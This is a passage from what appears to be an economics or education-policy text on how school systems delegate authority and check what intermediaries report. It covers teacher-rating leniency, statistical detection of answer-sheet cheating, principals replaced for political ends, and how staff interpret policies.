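Owners in Sialkot had the formal authority to adopt the method but little real authority. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat tested the effect of moving formal authority down a layer in an experiment with about 600 officers who buy supplies for public offices in Punjab, Pakistan (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2021). Monitors outside these offices must normally approve purchases, partly to prevent corruption. The researchers gave some officers more freedom to spend without prior approval, offered others a bonus for good value, and gave a third group both.

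Officers with more freedom paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they worked where the monitor approved purchases promptly.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior's interference does harm by discouraging the subordinate. Many of the Punjab monitors seem to have done harm more directly, by causing delays, so the lower prices aren't evidence that officers with more freedom worked harder. A bonus for the officer will achieve little if the monitor above him is the main obstacle, just as paying teachers achieved little in Mexico when their students weren't trying. When the monitor isn't the main obstacle, a bonus is more useful than moving his authority to the officer, which gains little.

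The experiment supports delegation only for purchases like those it covered, which were ordinary goods whose price and quality the researchers could compare across offices. When goods are harder to compare, an officer with more freedom might spend public money badly for years before anybody noticed.

The case for keeping a middle layer depends partly on whether the people in it know anything useful. *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (2021), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Nicholas Li and Laura Schechter, tests this in Paraguay, where the government gave some of the agents who advise farmers phones that let supervisors track their location. Before a lottery decided who got the phones, the researchers asked supervisors which agents should have priority.

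The phones had more effect on the agents the supervisors had chosen, so the supervisors knew something about their staff that helped predict who would respond to closer checking. A ministry that chose agents at random would not have used that knowledge.

This supports the assumption that a middle layer has private information, which most models in this field take for granted. However, the value of that information depends on the size of the programme. If every agent gets a phone, it doesn't matter whom the supervisor would have chosen. A ministry with good data of its own may also be able to make the prediction without him. The supervisors also had no obvious reason to mislead anybody about who needed a phone, while a principal who rates a teacher may have several.

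### Applying the results to schools

The Sierra Leone bonus worked partly because mothers could confirm whether a health worker had visited. Parents usually can't say whether a teacher spent half an hour on letters and sounds, so a district would have to base a teacher bonus on lesson observations, which are expensive, or on test scores, which encourage the kind of copying found in Mexico.

More visits also nearly always helped the villages, whereas a class doesn't always benefit from more lessons. A bonus for each lesson would pay the teacher in the reading example to drill pupils who didn't need it. She would probably teach closer to the recommended five lessons a week, and the district would receive excellent reports.

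The case for splitting a bonus between a principal and teachers is strong if the principal coaches the teachers and helps them plan, because his effort then probably makes theirs more productive. It is weaker if he only watches two lessons a year and fills in a rating. Deserranno and colleagues expect that workers should get a larger share where supervisors only monitor.

The Punjab result carries over most easily to purchases. If a principal has to wait until the end of the year for approval to buy reading books, letting him buy them himself could help even if he chooses books no better than the district does. For teaching, the district would first have to find out where the obstacle is. Freeing a teacher from her principal's instructions would help if he were insisting on lessons that her class didn't need. It wouldn't help the colleague with the old worksheets, because she already teaches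 as she likes.

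## Official records compared with what officials know

A school district that rewards people for good results or dismisses them for poor ones relies on records that those people helped to write. Researchers can check these records against a second measure, such as a principal's confidential opinion of a teacher or a retest of a class supervised by an outsider. They can't tell a principal's motive from the gap between the two alone, because kindness, caution and self-interest can all produce the same gap.

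### Two ratings of the same teacher

In March 2012, researchers interviewed 98 principals in Miami-Dade County, Florida, the fourth-largest school district in the United States. They named up to four teachers at each principal's school and asked the principal to rate their work from 1 ("very ineffective") to 6 ("very effective"). The district would never see the answers. A few weeks later, the same principals completed their official end-of-year evaluations, which the district could use to decide whose contract to renew. *Assessing Principals' Assessments* (Grissom and Loeb, 2017) compares the two sets of ratings.

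In private, the principals rated 15 per cent of the teachers in the ineffective half of the scale for their overall classroom work. On the official form, the principal gives each teacher one of four grades on each of seven standards, such as planning and communication. Across the whole district, only 2.9 per cent of teachers got less than "effective", the second-highest grade, on any standard. Because these two figures cover different groups of teachers, comparing the ratings teacher by teacher is more informative.

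| Private rating of classroom work (1 to 6) | Teachers | Average official rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 39 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 71 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 120 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 94 | 3.8 |

An official 3 means "effective", so even the teachers whom principals privately thought worst were officially rated effective. The official ratings were still informative. Principals gave almost only 3s and 4s, so an average of 3.2 means a 4 on roughly one standard in five, and 3.8 means a 4 on roughly four in five. The correlation between the official and private ratings was 0.55, or 0.62 after allowing for random error in both.

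Grissom and Loeb also compared the official and private ratings with each teacher's value added, an estimate of how much she raises her pupils' test scores after allowing for their earlier scores and backgrounds. In reading, both ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with value added. In mathematics, the private ratings had a somewhat higher correlation than the official ones (0.42 against 0.31).

A director who knew how principals use the form could therefore learn a good deal from it, much as the teacher in the cheap-talk model learns from a biased director's coarse grades. She would learn least about the bottom of the scale, where weak and adequate teachers both get mostly 3s, although she needs to tell them apart when she decides whom to help or dismiss.

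Differences between the forms may explain some of the gap. The two forms asked about different things, and principals probably find it easier to give somebody 3 out of 6 than 2 out of 4. It was also the first year Florida required evaluations with consequences for every teacher, and principals may have changed their habits later.

Principals were especially generous to teachers in their first two years, giving them higher official ratings than their private ratings predicted. Grissom suggests in *Do Principals Really Think All Teachers are Effective?*, an article in the education policy magazine Education Next, that principals may think beginners deserve some time to learn, or may worry that beginners have little job protection. However, the estimate for beginners is too imprecise to rule out chance once the researchers allow for differences between schools and principals.

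Teachers who were often absent did worse than predicted. So did Black teachers, by about 0.3 SD, although the difference could have been due to chance in comparisons within the same school. A director can't correct for uneven errors like these by subtracting the same amount from every prediction.

### What a low rating costs the principal

Complaints that American schools rate nearly all teachers as satisfactory predate the Miami study. In 2009, the non-profit The New Teacher Project reported that most districts rated fewer than 1 per cent of teachers unsatisfactory, although 81 per cent of administrators could name an ineffective teacher in their school. The federal government then gave states strong incentives to design stricter rating systems, and almost all did.

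Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, collected teacher evaluation results from 24 states. In the median state, about 3 per cent of teachers were rated below "proficient", the grade that marks acceptable work. The share ranged from 0.7 per cent in the lowest state to 28.7 per cent in New Mexico. Teaching quality surely doesn't differ that much between states, so much of the variation must come from the rating rules and local habits in applying them.

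Kraft and Gilmour then studied one large north-eastern district that introduced a new system in 2012. They asked principals and other evaluators what share of the teachers in their school were really below proficient, and what share they expected to be rated that way. They later looked up the actual ratings.

| Share of teachers below proficient | 2012/13 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|
| In the evaluators' judgement | 27.1% | 19.1% |
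| As the evaluators predicted the official ratings | 23.6% | 13.0% |
| In the official ratings | 6.6% | 6.3% |

In the first year, the evaluators expected to be almost as strict as they thought they should be. If they had planned all along to mislead the district, they would have predicted their ratings more accurately, so most of them probably became more lenient than they had intended during the year. By the third year they expected to be lenient, but were even more lenient than they expected. Their own judgements also became more favourable, perhaps because some weak teachers had improved or left. The evaluators estimated a share for the whole school and did not name teachers, so these figures are rougher than those from Miami.

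The district also required a provisional rating halfway through the year, with less at stake. Twice as many teachers were rated "needs improvement" then as at the end of the year. Some had presumably improved in between, but Kraft and Gilmour's interviews suggest that the higher stakes of the final rating explain most of the difference.

Of 24 principals interviewed, 14 said they lacked the time to give low ratings. School administrators must give each low-rated teacher a detailed improvement plan and make two to four unannounced observations. One middle-school principal said that nobody could follow through on ten such cases at once. An elementary-school principal had rated some teachers "proficient" in areas where they needed to improve, because two or three others needed his help more.

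Six talked about how hard it is to tell a teacher that her work is not good enough. No one admitted to raising a rating for that reason, though more than one said people avoid such conversations. Others thought a low rating would discourage a promising beginner or stop a teacher from listening to advice. Three worried that low ratings would go disproportionately to teachers who were not white.

Two feared getting somebody worse, because the district could fill a vacancy from its pool of tenured teachers who had no post. One had dismissed a poor mathematics teacher and got a worse replacement.

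One principal described giving a teacher an acceptable rating because the teacher had agreed to leave. This resembles the side deals in Tirole's theory, in which a supervisor hides bad news in return for a favour. The principal avoided a year of paperwork, and the teacher left with a clean record that would have misled any school that hired her next.

Most of the other reasons don't require a deal. In the earlier game, the principal stayed out of classrooms because visiting them was worse for him than the missing lessons were. In this district, every honest low rating created a lot of work for the person who gave it. The principal who feared a worse replacement may not have been biased in the sense used here, since a director who knew what he knew might also have kept the teacher.

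Kraft and Gilmour accordingly suggest ways to reduce the burden on evaluators. Districts could let expert teachers do some of the evaluating, stop forcing schools to take teachers from the pool, and provide central support for teachers with low ratings.

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 stopped the federal government from telling states how to evaluate teachers. According to the National Council on Teacher Quality, the number of states that required evaluations to include pupils' progress fell from 43 in 2015 to 30 in 2022. Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues compared states that adopted the reforms at different times and found no detectable effect on pupils' achievement on average. This may be because a system that leaves nearly all teachers above the line gives few of them a reason to change, but weak support for teachers could also explain it.

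### How much principals know

This comparison assumes that a principal's private opinion is accurate, which it may not be. In *When Principals Rate Teachers*, published in Education Next, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren tested such opinions in a school district in the western United States. In 2003, all 13 of the district's elementary-school principals confidentially rated 202 teachers from 1 to 10, including on how well they raised reading and mathematics scores. Jacob and Lefgren compared these ratings with the teachers' value added.

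Principals' ratings of teachers had a correlation of 0.32 with pupils' progress in reading and 0.36 in mathematics. Principals were good at identifying the strongest and weakest teachers but much worse at telling apart those in the middle. When they put a teacher in the top group for mathematics, they were right 69 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for random guesses. In reading, the figures were 52 and 14 per cent. Their reading ratings were more closely correlated with the average scores of a teacher's class (0.56) than with pupils' progress, so they seem to have given teachers some credit for being assigned strong pupils.

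Value added is also an imperfect measure, which may explain part of the disagreement. It predicted pupils' later gains better than the principals' ratings did, but the ratings also predicted them, whereas teachers' salaries were unrelated to pupils' progress.

Private ratings can be generous too. The average in this study was 8.1 out of 10, and the strictest principal averaged 6.7, although the principals knew that nobody in the district would see their answers. They may have thought that highly of their staff, or people may soften their opinions of colleagues even to strangers. If the principals did soften their opinions, the gap in Miami understates how far the official ratings were from a neutral judgement.

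Principals identify the weakest teachers fairly well, so the small number of low ratings on record can't be due to ignorance. The district lacks the information that principals are best placed to provide.

### Catching altered answer sheets

In many places, the people whom test scores reflect on also handle the papers, so the scores can be easier to distort than they look. In Chicago in the 1990s, elementary schools received the annual tests a week or two before the exam. Afterwards, school staff collected the answer sheets and "cleaned" them by removing stray marks and darkening faint ones. In their 2003 article *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in eight years of results, which included every pupil's answer to every question.

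Jacob and Levitt began with test scores. If somebody corrects a class's answers, its scores should jump and then fall back the next year, because the pupils did not learn anything extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked all classes from 0 to 1 by how much their pupils gained in one year, and again by how much the same pupils gained the following year. They then added the square of the first rank to the square of one minus the second. A class that ranked 0.95 and then 0.05 would get 1.81. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.50, and would get 1.15.

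Next they examined the answers. From each pupil's background and other test scores, they predicted how likely the pupil was to give each possible answer to each question. They then ranked classes on four signs of interference:

- a block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was very unlikely to arise by chance
- answers that were unusually alike across the whole test
- answers that were much more alike on some questions than on others
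- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with pupils elsewhere with the same total

Odd answers and odd score changes can each occur innocently, so the last step was to check how often they occurred together. Among classes with ordinary answers, the two were almost unrelated. Among the classes with the strangest answers, a jump in scores followed by a slump was much more common.

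Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating. As a hypothetical example, if 5 per cent of ordinary classes had a jump and a slump but 25 per cent of the most suspicious twentieth did, the excess would be 20 per cent of that twentieth, or 1 per cent of all classes.

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt's "Rotten Apples" estimated that serious cheating by school staff occurred in 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year. The true figure was probably higher, because the method missed many cases. When the researchers tested it on answer sheets they had altered, it caught only 4 per cent of cases in which three answers were corrected for a quarter of the class, and just over half of those in which six were corrected for half the class. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of good teachers whose pupils had made real gains of the same size.

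The best check came in spring 2002, when Chicago's schools chief, Arne Duncan, invited the two economists to help choose classes for a second test. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test three or four weeks after the first and closely controlled the answer sheets. The table shows reading results for four of the five groups, in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

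| Classes | Gain from 2001 to the official 2002 test | Change on the second test | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Lack of effort can't explain why the gains collapsed in the suspected classes. The staff told pupils in every group that the second test would not count, but the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept all of their gains. In classes with suspicious answers but no large gains, the official gains were slightly better than average, and about half of that gain disappeared on the second test.

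The fifth group was four classes that anonymous callers had accused. None looked suspicious enough for the method to select, but their reading scores fell by 6.8 points. Colleagues seem to have known something that the statistics did not show, although four classes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The school system could afford only about 120 retests, but Jacob and Levitt had estimated that about 200 classes cheated each year. Some principals resisted when the office wanted to retest many classes in their school, and a few refused. After the retests, the district investigated 29 classrooms. It fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.

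### Erasures, pass marks and repeated questions

Investigators who have the paper answer sheets can use a simpler method, which is to examine the erasures. Pupils sometimes change their answers, but they change some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. At Stratfield elementary, an award-winning school in Connecticut, the company that marked the 1996 tests found up to five times as many erasures as at other schools in the district, and 89 per cent of Stratfield's erasures changed a wrong answer to a right one. Scores fell when the pupils retook the test.

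Officials in Georgia applied the method to the whole state after the 2009 tests. They counted wrong-to-right erasures in every class and flagged classes far above the state average, many of them in Atlanta. The governor then sent investigators to interview staff. In 2011 they reported cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined and named 178 educators, including 38 principals. More than 80 confessed. The investigators blamed unrealistic targets set by the central office and a culture of fear in which people who complained were punished. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering.

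In Atlanta, the pressure to raise scores and the false reports passed through the same people. A superintendent who demanded higher scores from principals got them, and had less reason than anyone to ask how they were achieved.

Cheating can also show up in the distribution of marks. Until 2011, teachers in New York State marked the Regents exams, which pupils need to graduate from high school, in their own schools. If nobody interferes, the number of pupils at each mark should change smoothly from one mark to the next. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie and colleagues found too few pupils just below the pass mark of 65 and too many just above it. They estimated how many pupils should have been on each side by fitting a smooth curve to the marks further away. By this measure, teachers had raised the marks of about 40 per cent of the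 papers that would otherwise have fallen just short.

The state then stopped schools from marking these borderline papers a second time, and New York City began sending papers to teachers at other schools. The bulge above the pass mark disappeared, which strongly suggests that the markers had caused it.

Auditors can also check official test scores by retesting the same pupils. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, where the school ratings programme changed nothing in the classroom, has tested more than six million pupils a year since 2011. Abhijeet Singh had independent staff retest some of these pupils, using some of the same questions. Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, report that the official data showed twice as much achievement as the independent tests. An earlier paper, Singh (2020), also titled *Myths of Official Measurement*, found that the official data exaggerated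 achievement at all levels but especially among the weakest pupils, so the scores hid the low achievement that the state was testing pupils to find.

Within the same school, the gap was smaller in grades where pupils had different versions of the paper and outsiders did the marking. In Chicago, classes that combined two grades, and so took two different tests, were much less likely to show signs of cheating. Different versions make it harder for teachers to read out answers and for pupils to copy from each other, so part of the gap in Madhya Pradesh may come from teachers who let pupils copy.

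Singh then ran an experiment in more than 2,400 schools in another state, Andhra Pradesh. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Improving administrative data at scale* reports that pupils' scores on paper tests were 16 to 20 percentage points higher than on an independent retest, while scores on tablet tests were close to the retest. He also used the retests to check statistical methods developed in Italy for finding suspicious answers, and they worked in India too. A state can run these methods on data it already has, whereas it can't afford to retest millions of children.

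### Kindness, caution or self-interest

A principal who hides a weakness and a teacher who corrects an answer both leave the director with a record that makes the school look better than it is. Their motives matter because a remedy that addresses one motive may do nothing about another.

The strongest evidence for self-interest comes from Chicago. In 1996, the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national average in reading, and staff at these schools risked losing their posts. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classes and hardly changed in others. Teachers who cheated were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores did not count in the official results, and concentrated on pupils somewhat below the national average, whose scores could most easily affect the school's status. Teachers acting only out of kindness would have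 had no reason to choose pupils in this way.

Chicago also began holding back children who failed the tests, and cheating in weak classes rose after this change too. The child had more to lose under this policy than the teacher. Some teachers may have changed answers to save a nine-year-old from repeating third grade, and the answer sheets would look the same whether they did it for the child or for themselves.

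Kindness is the more likely motive in New York. Dee and colleagues found that changes to marks didn't seem to depend on whether schools or teachers stood to gain from better results. Teachers apparently didn't like to fail a pupil they knew by one or two marks. Pupils whose marks were raised to a pass were about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses, perhaps because nobody had made them learn the basics properly. Raising marks helped pupils who were close to dropping out and probably harmed some of the stronger ones.

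In teacher ratings, caution seems to matter most. The principals in Kraft and Gilmour's study mainly described the work and trouble that a low rating would bring. People rarely admit selfish motives in interviews, so this evidence probably understates them. But the evaluators' poor predictions of their own ratings also suggest that they responded to burdens they discovered along the way.

The Indian results are hard to explain. Singh found exaggerated scores in both private and government schools, even without strong rewards or penalties. An article on the website Ideas for India suggests that teachers care about scores once officials can see them for each school, and that block and district officials start to care when averages are reported for their areas. If so, no one at any of these levels has a clear reason to ask whether the scores are true.

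High stakes therefore aren't the only cause, and removing them wouldn't make every record honest. New York solved its problem by no longer letting people who knew the pupils grade borderline papers, a fix that works whatever the graders' motive. Teacher ratings are harder to fix this way, since principals are asked to rate teachers because they know them.

### Changing what schools teach by changing the principal

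People at the top can replace the people in the middle as well as try to get better information out of them. In Brazil, mayors run the municipal schools and appoint many of their principals. About 40 per cent of municipal principals are political appointees. Other schools in the same towns belong to the state government, and mayors have no say in them. National rules let local authorities and schools decide whether to teach certain subjects, including sex education.

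In *Religious Mayors, School Appointments, and Teenage Pregnancy*, Mello and Garcia (2026) studied two parties that have close ties to Pentecostal Protestant churches and want sex education left to families. Towns that elect mayors from these parties differ from other towns in many ways, so Mello and Garcia compared towns where the parties' candidates narrowly won with towns where they narrowly lost in the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections. Luck largely decides very close elections, and the two groups of towns had similar incomes, populations and shares of evangelical residents.

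After a narrow Pentecostal win in a mayoral election, municipal schools were 12.5 percentage points less likely to offer sex education, a fall of about 18 per cent. Their principals were 21.7 points more likely to have less than two years' experience, which shows that many mayors had replaced principals in their first year. Neither change occurred in state schools in the same towns. In a sample four times as large, narrow wins by other right-wing parties had no effect on sex education.

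Mello and Garcia found no change in municipal budgets, clinic staff or the supply of contraceptives, so a town's spending would not have revealed a new policy. The mayor did not need to send schools an instruction that a reluctant principal could weaken, because he could choose a principal who already agreed with him. In the persuasion models, the person at the end of the chain gains by choosing a demanding intermediary, but in these towns the mayor, at the top of the chain, chose one who suited him.

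The figures on sex education come from a questionnaire that principals fill in. To please the mayor, a new principal might report that the lessons had stopped when a teacher was still giving them. Principals do not control the register of births, which provides a second measure. Among girls who were nine or ten at the time of the election, the later birth rate was about 3 per 1,000 higher where the Pentecostal candidate had won, from a base of about 7.5. Girls who were already 16 or 17 showed no clear change. More girls also dropped out of municipal schools, and fewer received the HPV vaccine, which schools help to deliver and which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer.

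The end of sex education probably can't account for all the additional births. About 44 per cent of pupils attend municipal schools, and one in eight of those schools dropped the lessons, so about 5.5 per cent of girls lost them. To produce the whole increase, losing the lessons would have had to raise the birth rate among those girls by about 55 per 1,000, from a base of 7.5. Mello and Garcia treat the lessons as one sign of a wider change in the schools. Their estimates also show that fewer municipal schools offered lessons on preventing drug use and violence, although they describe those subjects as unaffected when discussing the results.

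A school district could use the same method by appointing principals who want its reading programme taught five times a week. It would then have less need to visit classrooms or collect forms, and its files would record only the new appointments. Whether pupils got the five lessons would still depend on the teachers. Mello and Garcia did not observe lessons, and they suggest future research on how career teachers respond to politically appointed principals.

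## Interviews, observation and surveys of how recommendations are interpreted

People can misread a policy and carry out their own version of it in good faith. Official records don't reveal this, because people who misunderstand an instruction tick the same box as people who follow it. To detect it, researchers have to ask people what they think the policy requires and then watch them work.

### New standards that looked familiar

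In the early 1990s, Michigan wanted its schools to teach pupils to reason about mathematics as well as follow procedures. Under the state's new standards, it was not enough for pupils to divide fractions correctly by turning the second one upside down and multiplying. They also had to know why this works.

In *Standards Deviation* (2004), the education researcher James Spillane describes how nine Michigan districts responded between 1992 and 1996. According to Edlefson's review of the same title (2004), Spillane's team held 165 interviews with district policymakers, sent a questionnaire to teachers in four grades, and interviewed and observed 32 of those teachers.

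One curriculum director concluded that the standards meant the same story problems schools had always set. The mistake is easy to make because a problem about sharing pizzas looks like the new kind of mathematics, even though a pupil can solve it by turning the fraction upside down.

Spillane's explanation is that people understand a new idea by fitting it to what they already know, a process he calls sense-making. They tend to mistake it for an idea they already have, matching the two by surface features. In another of his studies, 65 of 82 district administrators thought mathematics standards were mainly about particular materials or classroom activities, according to *Evidence-Based Decision Making* (Honig and Coburn, 2008), a review of research on district offices. *Policy implementation and cognition* (Spillane, Reiser and Reimer, 2002) turned sense-making into a general framework, in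 which a person's understanding depends on their existing beliefs, their situation and the form in which the policy reaches them.

In the cheap-talk models, a teacher may distrust the director's grades, but she always knows what they mean. The Michigan curriculum director understood the state's words differently from how the state meant them, which can happen even when everybody wants the same thing. Spillane argues that the distortion grows as a programme passes through more administrative levels, despite people's best intentions. In Williamson's model, a firm also loses part of each instruction at every layer, and sense-making is one possible reason.

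Michigan linked schools' accreditation and funding to its own tests, and every district wrote or revised its standards. Most of the changes affected which topics schools taught and in what order. Only three of the nine districts also pursued more demanding content and an understanding of how scientists investigate. State pressure seems to have had more effect on what officials already understood, such as a list of topics, than on what they had misread.

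But incentives could also explain this. A state can check a list of topics much more easily than it can check whether pupils reason well. The other six districts used their time only to meet the state's procedural requirements, as a district with no interest in the reform would also do.

Officials in the three successful districts understood the standards more deeply, whatever post they held. Their understanding depended on knowledge of the subject and long discussion of the new ideas. These districts found teachers who knew mathematics well, brought in universities and professional associations, and spent a lot of time on the standards. At least one less wealthy district managed this too. However, the successful districts may have spent the time because their leaders already wanted the reform, and that may partly explain their better understanding.

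### Principals and coaches as interpreters

Teachers often learn about a policy from their principal. In *Shaping Teacher Sensemaking* (2005), Coburn studied how principals in two California elementary schools influenced teachers' interpretations of changing reading policy. The principals affected which policy ideas reached teachers, joined staff conversations about what the ideas meant, and created very different conditions for learning about them. How they did this depended on their understanding of reading and their beliefs about how teachers learn.

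Suppose the director's memo on the reading programme goes to two principals who both support it. One thinks children learn to read mainly by matching letters to sounds, so he hands out the lesson plans and gives his teachers three afternoons to practise. The other thinks children learn mainly from good books, so she gives her staff the paragraph about enjoying reading and spends ten minutes on the rest. Neither has told the teachers anything false, and both could honestly report to the district that they promoted the programme, but only the first principal's teachers are likely to teach it as the director intended.

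Two schools are enough to show how a principal can do this but not how often principals do. People other than the principal can also have this influence. Coburn and Woulfin (2012), in *Reading Coaches and the Relationship Between Policy and Practice*, studied coaches who worked with teachers under Reading First, a federal programme. The coaches helped teachers learn new methods, but also pressured them, influenced how they understood the programme, and advised them which parts to concentrate on and which to ignore.

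A coach who tells a teacher to ignore part of a programme has understood it well enough to choose which parts to use. She may be choosing out of bias, or because she knows that this part doesn't suit the class.

People's goals can also affect how they interpret a policy. In *Principals' Sensemaking of Coaching for Ambitious Reading Instruction* (Matsumura and Wang, 2014), principals interpreted coaches' methods with their school's accountability targets in mind, and gave coaches more support when the methods seemed likely to help meet those targets.

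A district's superintendent can also shape how everyone below them understands a programme. *Using Improvement Science to Improve Instruction District-Wide* (Jansen, 2018) reports a study of two Michigan districts carrying out the same state programme for struggling schools during the 2016–17 school year. Jansen observed leadership meetings and the classrooms of 44 teachers in four schools, and interviewed the teachers, principals and superintendents. One superintendent said of the district's literacy programme, "We adhere to it with fidelity", while the other said that classrooms "should be a petri dish".

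These beliefs affected how each district designed and ran the programme, and in turn what teachers did. The comparison covers only two districts, so other differences between them could have played a part. But it shows a problem with surveys that ask teachers how closely they follow required materials. A teacher who replaces a weak lesson has departed from the programme in the first district, but may be doing what the superintendent wants in the second. Teachers in the two districts could therefore teach the same lesson and give opposite answers to the survey.

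### Arguing over what the evidence means

District staff have to interpret research and test scores as well as policies. Cynthia Coburn, Judith Toure and Mika Yamashita followed a midsize urban district from 2002 to 2005, using interviews, observation and documents. They analysed 23 decisions about teaching, each covered by at least three independent sources. They concluded that staff made decisions mainly by interpreting, arguing and trying to persuade one another. How staff saw a problem and which solutions they considered depended on what they already knew, the structure of the office, shortages of money and time, and changes of leadership.

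People disagree partly about what counts as good evidence. Coburn and Joan Talbert, who also studied a midsize urban district over a long period, found that some staff judged a study by its design, while others rejected any study from schools unlike their own. If the director showed both groups the four trials of the reading programme, the first would ask whether the researchers assigned schools by lottery, and the second would ask whether any of the schools had as many children who speak Spanish at home as their own. More trials of the same kind would persuade only the first group.

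Mary Kennedy, whose work Honig and Coburn review, studied decisions in 16 districts. In one, administrators saw that few pupils went on to college and concluded that the district needed more vocational education. The evidence allowed other conclusions, and they could equally have decided that schools should prepare pupils better for college. From then on, they based decisions on their conclusion rather than the figures, which is another case of uncertainty absorption. Kennedy examined 14 decisions closely and found none in which evidence had an effect without this kind of interpretation.

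In another case, a curriculum director who had just finished a master's degree in deaf education decided that test scores for all the district's pupils showed a need for a new programme in deaf education. The director may have sincerely read the scores this way after years of studying the subject, or may have wanted a use for the degree. An interview would probably not settle the question, because the director would give the same answer in either case.

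Other research in the same review suggests that self-interest affects how staff use evidence. Jane Hannaway gave beepers to more than 70 administrators in one district to sample what they were doing during the day. They were under strong pressure to justify their work, but the evidence rarely showed clearly that an activity was worthwhile. They tended to use evidence when it helped them gain an advantage with colleagues and superiors, and avoid it when it would not make them look competent. A researcher who documented her own district's practices found that staff cited research to win over the school board, even for programmes they had chosen without it.

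### Research that travels in slides

In national surveys, 70 to 88 per cent of school and district leaders say they use research "frequently" or "all the time", depending on the type of decision. Coburn, Spillane and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Organizational Routines in Research Use in Four Large Urban School Districts*, looked at what this means in practice. Over 18 months they interviewed leaders two to four times each in four of the largest American districts, and analysed the 140 interviews that dealt with training teachers in reading and writing.

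Only one leader named a peer-reviewed publication, a 2000 review of research on early reading. Leaders were more likely to mention test results, well-known academics, or books written for teachers. In three of the four districts, between a third and two-fifths of the leaders involved named any source of information. In the fourth, 13 of 15 did, but they mostly named people and materials from a single university project.

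The survey answers may be honest, because district leaders count magazine articles and even their own data as "research". Someone who reads a popular book on guided reading can truthfully say that she uses research all the time, although the book may contain little information about how strong the evidence is.

Leaders nearly always mentioned research in connection with designing the training, hardly ever when they described delivering it, and never when they described evaluating it. But research reached the trainers because the designers had put it into the slides. Coburn and colleagues call this "latent use".

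In one district, two outside organisations drafted the training slides with literacy staff, who also reviewed them. Staff from other departments commented, and both groups revised the slides again. Literacy staff then used them to train other district staff, who trained specialists, who trained teachers in their schools. A literacy leader described the materials as scripted, down to what the trainer should say. Mexico's training cascade also passed material through several people, but a script leaves each trainer less to remember and less room to change the material.

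A script keeps the content intact, but it doesn't help a trainer answer a teacher who asks how sure the researchers were, unless the designers included that information.

Another district created a similar set of slides for its training sessions but did not connect them to its online courses or its visits from an outside organisation, and leaders mentioned no research in connection with either. The message did not reach the courses or visits because no one had the job of passing it on, not because of a misunderstanding or a conflict of interest. Coburn and colleagues relied on staff accounts of how the work was organised, so the real process may have been messier.

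The designers mostly received feedback from the people they had trained. In the district with the scripted slides, staff used this feedback to raise satisfaction from around 50 per cent to consistently above 80 per cent over a year. The colleague with the old worksheets could have been among the satisfied teachers if she thought the training confirmed what she already did.

### Nine accounts from one school

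In *Problems and Decisions in School A*, Tilley (2020) examined a survey that asked educators to describe a recent decision in their school and the problem behind it. Nine people from one school gave usable answers, describing seven different decisions. Three described the same decision, to adopt a reading programme. One said its purpose was to meet the core standards, another that it supplemented an existing programme, and the third that it would help pupils engage more deeply with texts and carry this into their writing.

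The three reasons matter more than the seven decisions, which are not surprising because a school makes many decisions in two years and the survey let people choose. The reasons could all be correct, because the people who chose the programme may have had several purposes. But a teacher who thinks the programme is a supplement will probably keep her old lessons and add the new ones when she has time, while a teacher who thinks it is there to meet the standards is more likely to replace the old lessons. If the principal never explained the purpose, each teacher has made a sensible guess.

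### More children than hours

Sometimes people understand a policy, agree with it and still can't carry it out. In 1977 Richard Weatherley and Michael Lipsky published a study of three Massachusetts school systems in the first year of a new special education law. The law required a team to assess each child who might need help, involve the parents and write an individual plan. Schools had far more work without enough extra staff.

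Staff coped by limiting the number of assessments, taking some children ahead of others, and shortening the paperwork and procedures. Children who disrupted lessons, or whose needs would be cheap to meet, tended to come first. The officials who wrote the law had not made these choices. Weatherley and Lipsky called teachers and other front-line staff "street-level bureaucrats", because how they cope with their workload largely determines the policy that the public receives.

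Suppose a school has 200 staff hours for assessments in a term, a proper assessment takes 12 hours, and teachers refer 40 children. Staff can assess 16 children properly and leave 24 waiting, or give each child five hours. Both options break the rules, so explaining the law again won't help, and stricter checks will only affect which rules staff break. Game theorists can treat the shortage as a strong disincentive to obey, as with the principal who stayed out of classrooms because visits took too much of his time. But Weatherley and Lipsky also found that staff had some choice about whom to neglect, and that their own interests influenced it.

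Competition for time can hurt one subject without affecting another. In *Leading Systemwide Improvement in Elementary Science Education*, Seeber, Spillane and colleagues (2024) studied leaders in 12 districts who were trying to improve elementary science teaching. Reading and mathematics received preferential treatment, partly because federal and state policies had long concentrated on them. Leaders responded by combining science with other subjects, having some teachers specialise in it, and buying curriculum materials. If a science programme gets only 20 minutes a week, that alone doesn't show that teachers have misunderstood it.

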